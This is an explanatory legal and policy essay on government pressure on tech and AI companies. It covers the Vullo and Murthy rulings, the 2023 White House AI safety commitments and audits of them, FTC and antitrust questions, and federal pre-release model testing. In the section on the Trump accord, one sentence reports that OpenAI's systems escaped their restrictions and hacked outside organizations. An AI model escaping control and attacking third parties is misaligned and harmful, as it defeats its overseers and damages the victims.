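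The Vullo opinion clearly supports Lakier on promises of leniency and on failed attempts. It is less clear whether the opinion abolished any minimum level of pressure. Sotomayor overruled no earlier decisions and kept close to the facts, and a judge who finds a threat trivial can still hold that nobody could reasonably have understood it as a threat. Lakier herself expects some courts to read the decision narrowly.

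She also answers the objection that such a rule would silence regulators. Officials could still criticize a company harshly or tell it that it is wrong, but they could not give it an instruction and attach a penalty. They run little risk if they explain the legal basis for their concern and state what powers they actually have. On her view, an official could lawfully email a developer to say that its chatbot had given a user a workable recipe for nerve gas, but could not add that the company's pending merger might depend on its answer.

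### Why the social media plaintiffs lost

During the pandemic and the 2020 election, social media platforms removed or demoted many posts they considered false. Officials from the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency often contacted the platforms about such posts. Some messages were blunt. When Facebook failed to remove one post, a White House official complained that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." White House staff also publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from most liability for users' posts.

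Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued in 2022. A federal judge in Louisiana ordered many officials to stop urging platforms to remove protected speech, and the Fifth Circuit upheld a narrower version of the order. The Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) reversed that decision by six votes to three without reaching the question of coercion. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that no plaintiff had standing to ask for the order. Her reasoning went in steps:

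1. The platforms, not the officials, had restricted the posts. A federal court cannot redress harm that comes from the independent choices of someone outside the lawsuit, so the plaintiffs had to show that the platforms acted because of the officials.
2. Each link had to be specific. A plaintiff needed evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's posts on it. The Fifth Circuit had treated the officials, the platforms and the plaintiffs as three single blocs.
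3. The platforms had their own reasons. Facebook was deleting posts about false cures by January 2020, and it announced a broader COVID-19 policy in early February 2021, before the White House officials began contacting it. Platforms also told officials several times that posts they had flagged broke no rule.
4. The dates often did not fit. Three plaintiffs were doctors who had criticized lockdowns or mandates, and each first faced restrictions in 2020, before the White House and the CDC entered discussions with the platforms concerned.
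5. Past harm was not enough, because the plaintiffs wanted an order about the future. Most of the White House's contacts took place in 2021 and had slowed to a trickle by August 2022, when the individual plaintiffs joined the case.
6. An order against the officials would probably not have changed anything. A platform that had adopted a policy under pressure was free to keep it, and Facebook was still restricting vaccine posts in 2023.

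Of the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against mask and vaccine mandates, came closest to establishing standing. Facebook had restricted her pages repeatedly, and some of the restricted posts concerned subjects that the CDC had raised with the company. But Facebook began limiting her reach in October 2020, before almost all of those contacts, and she gave no dates for several fact-checks that she blamed on the CDC. Justice Barrett accepted that Hines might have "eked out" a link to past harm, but found no sign that the harm would happen again.

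The plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear other people the platforms had silenced. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad", because it would let every user sue over the censorship of anyone they wanted to read. To sue, a listener must have a concrete and specific connection to the speaker.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, wrote a dissent that focused on Hines and Facebook. He argued that the White House had pushed Facebook into tougher policies in 2021 and that those policies still applied to Hines when she sued, which was enough for standing. He compared the case to the Court's 2019 census ruling, in which states had standing to challenge a citizenship question because noncitizens would predictably respond less often.

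On the merits, Justice Alito considered the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional", a phrase that *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, from the Louisiana Attorney General's Office, later quoted. He thought the conduct was subtler than Vullo's but no less coercive, because Facebook depended on the government for its legal immunity and feared antitrust action. He warned that officials who read the two 2024 decisions together would learn that a sophisticated enough coercive campaign might succeed.

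The majority was more convincing on the evidence. Hines herself had never claimed some of the links Alito drew, and Barrett wrote that many of the trial judge's factual findings appeared to be clearly wrong. Alito's warning is harder to answer. Lakier, who thinks the case was poorly argued, makes a similar criticism of the rule itself. *Vullo* had just relieved plaintiffs of proving that the pressure worked, but *Murthy* made most of them prove it anyway to get into court. Plaintiffs are poorly placed to do so, since only the official and the company know what passed between them. The NRA could describe Vullo's private meeting only because it had a confidential source.

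### How both cases ended

Neither group of plaintiffs obtained a final ruling that officials had coerced anyone. The social media case went back to Louisiana, where in November 2024 the judge allowed more evidence-gathering on standing. On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order saying the Biden administration had "trampled free speech rights", and the government lost its reason to defend the case. By March 2026, two of the doctors who had sued had left the case to take jobs at the health department, a defendant in the suit.

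The remaining parties signed a settlement on March 23, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the cybersecurity agency from threatening platforms with punishment to make them suppress posts. It lasts ten years and protects only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. Officials may still give platforms information and call posts wrong. If an agency breaks the terms and does not fix the violation within 15 business days, the judge may only order it to retract the statement and declare the statement void.

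The decree does not acknowledge that the Biden administration censored posts, although the Missouri Attorney General's Office announced that it "acknowledges" this. The passage about censored posts only summarizes the plaintiffs' allegations, and the parties agreed that the settlement was no admission on any issue of fact or law, except where it expressly stated otherwise. The Georgetown researcher Renée DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, points out that two of the three subjects listed in that passage, the Hunter Biden laptop story and the 2020 election, predate the Biden administration. She argues that a settlement normally reflects a bargain between real opponents, and that here the defendant "wanted to lose".

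The decree gives AI developers and their users nothing to rely on, because it does not cover AI companies, the White House or the FBI. It also ended the case that was most likely to produce a ruling on how far officials may go in pressuring technology companies.

The NRA's suit ended on different grounds, qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. The Second Circuit granted Vullo immunity in July 2025, reasoning that in 2018 no precedent had clearly covered pressure on businesses, such as insurers, that were not themselves engaged in expression. The NRA asked the Supreme Court to rule that an obvious violation needs no closely matching precedent. The Court declined to hear the case on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The denial was not a ruling on the merits,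 but it left the immunity decision in place, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case* reported.

The Institute for Justice objected in *Public Interest Law Firm Urges Supreme Court to Overturn Qualified Immunity* (2025) that Vullo had escaped liability after the justices found her actions unconstitutional. The justices had found only that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation. The NRA won 9–0 on the principle but recovered nothing.

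A state official who copied Vullo's methods today could not easily get immunity by claiming the law was unclear, because the 2024 decision made the rule clear. An official who pressed a developer about its chatbot could still argue that the rule's application was unclear, since no appeals court has decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. Federal officials have little need for immunity, because the statute that lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights does not cover them, and the Supreme Court has refused to allow damages claims for First Amendment violations without a statute. Someone coerced by a White House official can therefore usually seek only a court order governing future conduct, which *Murthy* made hard to get.

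### Who could sue over a changed model

Suppose a White House official tells a developer that its public chatbot should stop discussing the side effects of a vaccine, and hints at an antitrust investigation. The developer then makes the model decline such questions. Several people might want to sue, and each would have to prove something different. No court appears to have decided a case like this, so the table applies the 2024 decisions by analogy.

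| Who sues | The injury | What they must prove | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Interference with its own choices about the model | A threat meant to suppress speech, whether or not it worked | Fear of the official, and doubt over whether the model's output is speech |
| A user | The model refuses a question it used to answer | This official pressed this developer on this topic first, the pressure caused the change, and an order would help | Finding out about the contact, and ruling out the developer's own reasons |
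| A researcher | A specific project loses its material | The same as a user, with a better record of what changed and when | Showing why the model changed |
| The maker of a model that another company hosts | The host removes the model | The official's threat caused the removal, and an order or damages would help | The host may say that it acted for its own reasons |

The developer has by far the easiest case. Lakier notes that the direct target of a threat need not show that the pressure changed anything, because the threat itself interferes with its editorial freedom. But it is hard to persuade targets to sue, because a company that needs merger approvals, licenses or a quiet relationship with its regulator usually gains more by complying. In the Backpage case, the website sued, not the credit card companies that officials had pressured. When the Federal Communications Commission pushed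 television networks into a "family viewing" policy in the 1970s, the screenwriters sued. Anthropic did sue the Pentagon, but only after officials had carried out their threat.

An AI user who sues faces every step of the *Murthy* analysis, and some steps are harder than they were for Hines. Facebook told her when it restricted her account, but a developer can change a model's behavior through training or hidden instructions without announcing it. The same model may also answer a question one day and refuse it the next for no reason anyone can identify. Developers had policies on medical advice long before any official contacted them, so a company could almost always cite its own reason.

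Even the nature of the injury is uncertain. A user who only wants to read the answer is claiming a right to listen, which requires a specific connection to a speaker, and there may be no speaker. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let a chatbot company invoke its users' right to receive the output, so no user had to show standing. A novelist who uses the model to draft her own book could instead claim that the official suppressed her speech. She would not need to identify another speaker, although she could still write the book without the model.

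A researcher could overcome part of this by putting the same thousand questions to every version of a model, which can show within days when it stopped answering and on which subjects. Such records would have filled the gaps left by Hines's undated fact-checks. They might show that the refusals began a week after an official's speech, but not whether the developer acted because of the speech, a lawsuit or a new internal policy. To show that, the researcher would need emails that a court is unlikely to order anyone to produce until the case has survived a motion to dismiss.

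Users and researchers would also struggle to get a useful remedy. An order against the official would not require the developer to retrain the model, just as an order in *Murthy* would not have required Facebook to restore a post. If the official made the request in a single phone call, there might be no continuing pressure for a court to stop.

The maker of a hosted model is in a position like that of the NRA, or of the publishers in *Bantam Books*, who could sue even though the commission had written to other businesses. If a host removed the model, its maker would know exactly which product had disappeared and when. If the host had carried the model without complaint until an official called, that would be strong evidence of pressure.

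### Pressure on answers and pressure to test

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, put pressure on Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI over their chatbots' answers. In letters to the companies, he complained that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last when users asked them to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might be deceptive business practices under state consumer law and demanded internal records on how the companies shaped their chatbots' responses. At the time, Missouri was still suing federal officials for pressuring social media platforms.

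Most of the four factors count against Bailey. He had authority to enforce the consumer law he cited, he mentioned legal consequences, and his tone was accusatory. It is unclear how the companies interpreted the letters, and none of them appears to have sued. His best defense would be that he asked for information and did not order a new ranking. A state may investigate fraud, and a company that advertised its chatbot as neutral while secretly biasing it could be deceiving customers. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, not a statement about the product, and no state could pass a law requiring chatbots to rank one president above another. If a court found that Bailey wanted the ranking changed, the letters would closely fit the rule in *Vullo*.

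Bailey was objecting to an answer he disliked as much as demanding one he preferred. No court has squarely decided whether officials may coerce a company into carrying more speech of a certain kind. Lakier argues that the same rule should apply, because the First Amendment protects the choice not to speak as well as the choice to speak. Normally only the company could sue, since no speaker has lost a platform. One example would be a developer that an official had pressured into adding praise of a president or a government health warning.

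*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, but testing a model in a laboratory, guarding its weights against theft, and repairing a flaw that lets outsiders take control of the system are conduct. If an official threatened to delay a license until a developer tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, the developer could not rely on *Bantam Books*. It would have to argue that the official lacked legal authority or had acted arbitrarily. If the official only requested the test, a court would usually have nothing to review.

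Officials have long used this kind of pressure outside speech. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy made steel companies cancel a price increase by threatening them with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts. They raised prices again within a year because the increase was worth more to them than the president's goodwill. A safety test costs a developer far less than a price freeze cost the steelmakers, but a voluntary test would also be the first thing a developer dropped if delays became expensive.

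The three sample requirements therefore come out differently when officials ask for them under threat:

- **(a) Test for dangerous capabilities.** This raises a speech problem only if the developer must also wait for permission to release the model.
- **(b) Publish a safety report.** Officials may ask for a report, but a threat would compel speech. A demand to hand test results privately to an agency is easier to defend than a demand to publish them.
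- **(c) Refuse requests for mass-casualty weapons instructions.** This restricts what the model says, so *Bantam Books* applies if the output is speech. Officials may explain which answers are dangerous and which laws might apply.

The third case exposes a gap in Lakier's reading. A carefully drafted statute with requirement (c) might survive strict scrutiny, but on her view a threat would be unlawful even if the statute would be valid. In *Bantam Books* the Court did not weigh the state's interest once it had found an informal restraint. The government could reply that it is not evading the First Amendment if it could lawfully impose the rule directly. That reply has some force, but without a statute the official has no rule to enforce and a judge has none to check for narrowness. Officials who want refusals to be mandatory would do better to ask Congress for a statute.

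By the same reasoning, reviewing a model before its release is mostly testing, whereas a request to withhold cryptography research concerns what people publish.

### Proposals to bring the contacts into the open

Because the companies rarely sue and other people rarely know enough to sue, several reformers want officials to disclose what they ask for. Lakier describes model legislation from civil liberties advocates that would require federal officials to disclose publicly when they contact social media companies about the speech they carry, what they ask or tell the companies to do, and why. A bill House Republicans introduced in 2023 went further and barred officials from influencing or coercing platforms to remove lawful speech. It made exceptions for law enforcement and national security, but required officials who used them to report the details to congressional committees and the head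 of their agency.

Both proposals concern social media. Lakier sees no reason for that limit, and an AI version would be easy to write, but the national security exception would matter much more for AI than it does for social media. Requests about weapons instructions or hacking tools are the most likely to affect a model's safety, and nearly all of them would fall within the exception. A report to Congress, as in the 2023 bill, followed by publication after a year or two, would keep sensitive details secret while a danger lasted and still let users learn who had asked for a change, though it would not protect anyone before publication.

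Lawmakers could instead put the duty on companies, as Lakier also suggests, comparing it to the ownership reports that Congress required of corporations in 2021. That would compel speech, so a developer could challenge it. But a dated list of requests from officials contains facts about the company's own dealings, and the developer would not have to give an opinion on whether a request was proper. The list is therefore much closer to the emissions figures that the Ninth Circuit let California demand than to the content policies in *X Corp.*

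Lakier also proposes that Congress let people claim damages from federal officials who coerce the suppression of speech. Plaintiffs would then have a reason to sue over past harm without having to predict future pressure, though they would still have to prove that the official caused the harm. She also suggests that Congress reduce the discretionary powers, such as broadcast licensing, that make a regulator's hints so effective. Neither change looks likely soon, but agencies can act without Congress. In 2024, the FBI issued guidelines that require its staff to make clear to platforms that they are offering information, not giving orders.

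Lakier suggests that companies limit how their staff respond to official requests. A developer could send every request to one office, record it, and change the model only for reasons that it would accept from any outside expert. The record would help the company if it sued an official for coercion. It would also help an official who had done nothing wrong, by showing that the developer had its own reasons for the change.

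## The 2023 White House commitments and what became of them

Officials can also make their requests in public. On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced at the White House that seven AI companies had promised to take safety measures. No statute required the promises, and a company that refused would not have lost a contract. The promises remain the best evidence of what government can get from AI developers by asking, because researchers later checked whether the companies had kept them.

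### What the companies promised

The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. All sixteen accepted essentially the same eight commitments, which appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

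The companies agreed to have both their own staff and outside experts test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and self-copying. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, share information about risks, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each major new model. Their promises to study societal risks and to use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change were much vaguer.

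In the July version, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else already released, so a company whose models trailed the leaders had promised very little about them. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model.

Under the commitments, companies did not need an outside group's approval to release a model, and they had to report risks such as bias or inappropriate use but not eliminate them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*. The commitments included two of the three sample requirements, testing for dangerous capabilities and publishing a safety report. They did not include refusing requests for weapons instructions, which would be the hardest of the three to impose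 by direct mandate.

### Persuasion or threat

The talks took about two months. In May, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the companies' leaders to stress their responsibility for making safe products, as Biden recalled in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In June, Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said that companies were "stepping forward" with commitments the administration was still working on. Officials chose voluntary commitments partly because they worried that regulation would be too slow, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023).

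The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and Biden said AI would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". Zients told NPR that the administration would use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). He also told Axios (2023) that Congress would need to pass legislation.

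Zients's remark about enforcement comes closest to a threat under *Vullo*, since the federal government buys from these companies and can investigate them. But he made it after the companies had agreed, and he was talking about enforcing their promises, not punishing anyone who declined to make them.

Signing also did not protect a company from regulation, whereas complying with a threat lets the target avoid the harm. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, whether or not they had signed. The private talks may have been less polite, but no company appears to have complained about them.

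The companies also had their own reasons to agree. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that big companies like such arrangements because they expect the resulting rules to benefit them, while newcomers have no say. The public evidence suggests that the companies the White House persuaded were already willing to make the commitments.

### Which promises a law could require

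A statute could have imposed some of the eight commitments with little First Amendment risk. The table sorts all eight by how strong a speech objection a direct mandate would face.

| Commitment | Speech objection to a law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for misuse, security and societal risks | Weak | Testing is conduct, although the companies also promised to publish their procedures |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Weak | Security is conduct |
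| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Weak | Paying a reward is conduct |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | Moderate | The law would compel disclosure, but mostly of facts and not to the public |
| Prioritize research on societal risks | Moderate | A company's choice of research topics is close to expression |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | Moderate | Funding research is conduct, but the promise to educate citizens involves speech |
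| Publish capabilities, limits and societal risks | Strong in part | Test scores are facts, but views on fairness and societal risk may be opinions |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | Strong in part | The law would add a message to works that may be a user's own expression |

The commitment to mark AI-generated content is the most complicated. A label saying that software made a picture states a plain fact, so a state would defend a labeling law under the lenient *Zauderer* test for commercial disclosures. That defense works less well for a political cartoon that a user made with an image generator than for an advertisement, because the cartoon is not commercial speech. An invisible mark that only a detection tool can read would burden the cartoonist less than a caption across the picture. The 2023 commitment allows invisible marks, does not require marks to identify the user, and exempts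 content that people can easily tell from reality. A legislature could copy those limits to make its law easier to defend.

Under the distinction the Ninth Circuit drew in its climate ruling, a law could probably require companies to report test results, but requiring them to discuss their models' effects on "fairness and bias", as the commitment does, would be legally riskier.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

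*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check of whether companies kept the commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question asked about. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on every question, using documents published by December 31, 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

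The average score was 53.3%, and the range was wide:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The other companies had had at least 15 months.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list among eleven companies that scored zero but give full marks in their detailed scores. Either way, most of the companies published no evidence that they were protecting their model weights.

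Companies scored worst on weight security, rewards for reporting flaws (34%) and testing (35%), although a law could require all three with little legal risk. They averaged 64% on public reporting and 92% on marking AI content, where laws would face stronger legal objections. The 92% is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

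Part of this pattern comes from the method. Anyone can see a published report, but a company may guard its weights well and tell nobody, and reports were all the companies had promised to publish. The study therefore measures only what the public can verify. That still matters, because outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its security promise. The White House had created no way to monitor the promises, and the researchers recommend that future commitments specify what counts as proof and require regular progress reports.

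It is also unclear whether the promises changed anything. The seven original signers averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. The study did not compare signers with non-signers, or with the signers' own conduct before 2023.

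MIT Technology Review did an earlier check on the first anniversary of the commitments and reached similar conclusions from the companies' own answers. According to Wang and colleagues, it found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research but less on sharing information and on reports by outsiders. Neither check covers the models now in use.

### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order when he took office in January 2025 but did not cancel the commitments, which were the companies' own promises. The companies had said they intended to keep them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" took effect. That wording does not specify federal regulations, so a company could now argue that California's SB 53, which requires published safety frameworks, has ended its promise to report publicly, at least in part.

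By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed several of the commitments from its website without announcing it, including its promises to share information about risks and to study bias. The watchdog group The Midas Project noticed the removal, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honor its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

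The practices have largely outlasted the web page. In its July 2026 account of its commitments, Anthropic says it publishes a detailed document with each new model family and a risk report every three to six months. Its entries on testing, cybersecurity and reporting refer to pledges such as the Group of Seven's code of conduct, and none cites the 2023 commitments. Anthropic therefore seems to report on its models mostly for other reasons.

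Trump later sought voluntary promises of his own. On September 29, 2026, after OpenAI's systems had escaped their restrictions and hacked outside organizations, he and leading technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

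The accord commits companies to less than they promised in 2023. It provides only that they "should" adopt the controls and that it may make sense to turn them into law later (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Asked whether it was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Amodei called it only a start. Elon Musk said the companies had agreed to grade "each other's homework", which he thought better than each grading its own (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*).

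### How a broken promise can break the law

A promise to the White House is not a contract, but a company that breaks a public promise can violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its public promises about privacy. Facebook settled by accepting an order to stop, and in 2019 it paid a $5 billion penalty for violating that order.

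An AI developer's safety promises could support a similar case. OpenAI, for example, published all the 2023 commitments on its own site in *Moving AI governance forward*, so customers could read them as the company's own statements. If a developer promised a safety report for every major model, then released one without a report while still advertising the promise, the FTC would have a straightforward claim.

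This kind of enforcement mostly avoids the problems that a direct mandate raises, because the company chooses what to say and the government only requires that what it tells customers be true. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. A developer might answer that a statement about risks to society is an opinion, not a sales claim, as the Ninth Circuit found with social media companies' views on hate speech. But a false claim that it had tested a model would still be unprotected.

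Most of the 2023 promises are too vague to enforce this way. A judge could not easily decide whether a company had failed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier for privacy than for the security of model weights. It cannot penalize a company simply for changing its mind, so a developer that openly withdrew a promise before breaking it would have a good defense. Quietly deleting the promise from a website would be a weaker defense.

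In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The investigation covers misleading claims about product safety, among other subjects. Nothing reported so far ties the subpoenas to the 2023 commitments, and the FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws.

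### Why a company might promise less

Deception law applies only to companies that make claims. Suppose one developer promises 30 days of safety testing before each release and cuts it to 20 under commercial pressure, while a competitor promises nothing and tests for five days. The first developer tested four times as long, but it is the only one the FTC could accuse of deceiving customers about its testing schedule. Its lawyers will advise it to promise less next time, or to write "we aim to" instead of "we will".

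The pressure also comes from competition. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. The 2023 version committed it to pause training and deployment if a model's capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. The new one drops that unconditional commitment and puts more weight on publishing information about risks, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*. Anthropic argued that if it alone kept such commitments, it would fall behind other developers while doing little to reduce the overall risk, according to *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

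The evidence that fear of the FTC makes companies promise less is indirect. Anthropic now has one document for complying with SB 53 and other legal requirements and a separate one for its voluntary policy, which it says may go beyond the law or differ from it. A careful lawyer would recommend this because it shows regulators which statements the company regards as obligations.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by making every developer publish a safety policy, so that silence is no longer the safest choice. Deception law could then hold each developer to what it wrote. But developers could still write weak policies, and the requirement would face the same First Amendment questions as other disclosure laws.

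### Promises that competitors make together

Developers that fear falling behind by keeping a safety promise alone could all make it together, but antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less or to release products later can fall under that ban.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling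 for the industry to slow down together and the leaders of the other three developers endorsed his proposals.

The plaintiffs object to a joint "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, but not to safety measures in general. They accept that one company may slow down alone and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They would allow a choice like OpenAI's decision later that month to cancel its Astra 6.1 model after its own tests showed that the model did not meet safety standards.

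The suit's obvious weakness is that the plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and executives who publicly share an opinion have not necessarily agreed to do anything. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", but that is an opinion about the industry and does not set a release schedule. The plaintiffs will need evidence from private talks, or proof that the companies changed their plans in ways that made sense only if the others did the same.

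If they proved an agreement, safety would be a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. A judge could apply the same reasoning to developers who agreed to delay their models.

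The antitrust risk of a joint commitment depends on what the companies promise. Competitors often write technical standards together, and courts usually allow it if the process is open and does not exclude competitors unfairly. Agreeing on a common method for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen would be fairly safe, as would sharing warnings about security flaws. A joint minimum standard that kept some models off the market would be riskier, and a joint pause would be the riskiest. The 2023 commitments were mostly at the safe end. The companies agreed to join a forum for sharing information and best practices, but the commitments did not limit any company's output.

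Government encouragement does not remove the antitrust risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that federal officials' knowledge and tacit approval did not excuse price fixing by oil companies. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting its safety work. Eleven days after the subscribers sued, the companies signed Trump's accord, agreeing to meet regularly to set best practices. The president's signature shows that the companies were not conspiring in secret, but it gives them no immunity, and only Congress could give them a lasting exemption.

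### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments, AI executives and researchers to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Leaders of eight other countries, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, took part, as did the US Treasury secretary and executives from seven companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The French presidency announced that the companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed the text, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

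The terms resemble those of 2023, with some improvements. ABC Color reports that developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to interrupt them. Signers will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, in one public collection. That comes close to the public verification that Wang and colleagues found missing from the White House commitments. Governments also made promises, including confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm.

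The French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews notes. Without a deadline, it is hard to show that a signer has broken its word, because a company that has published nothing by next year could say it is still preparing to. That would also make it difficult for the FTC to treat the pledge as a deceptive claim, unless a company advertised that it already met the terms.

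The call remains open to new signers, but joining is voluntary. Developers have the most reason to stay out if they expect their test results to compare badly with their competitors' in a public collection.

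## The "voluntary" government review of frontier models before release

Companies that signed the 2023 commitments promised to let outside experts test their models, and a year later the federal government became one of the testers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before anyone else received them. Taking part is voluntary, but ten days later a government letter led Anthropic to take two models offline, and Axios reported in December that officials had rejected other models.

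### The testing agreements

On August 29, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that became CAISI the next year. The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement from the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The announcement did not give the institute a say over whether a company released a model.

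The agreements outlasted the Biden administration. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced that it had renegotiated both and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also allowed testing in classified facilities, where officials can check for dangers they could not describe to a company's staff.

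The agreements did not provide for public reports on the tests or include every frontier developer, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. CAISI still published some of its assessments. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the center for showing the public how leading Chinese models compared with American ones.

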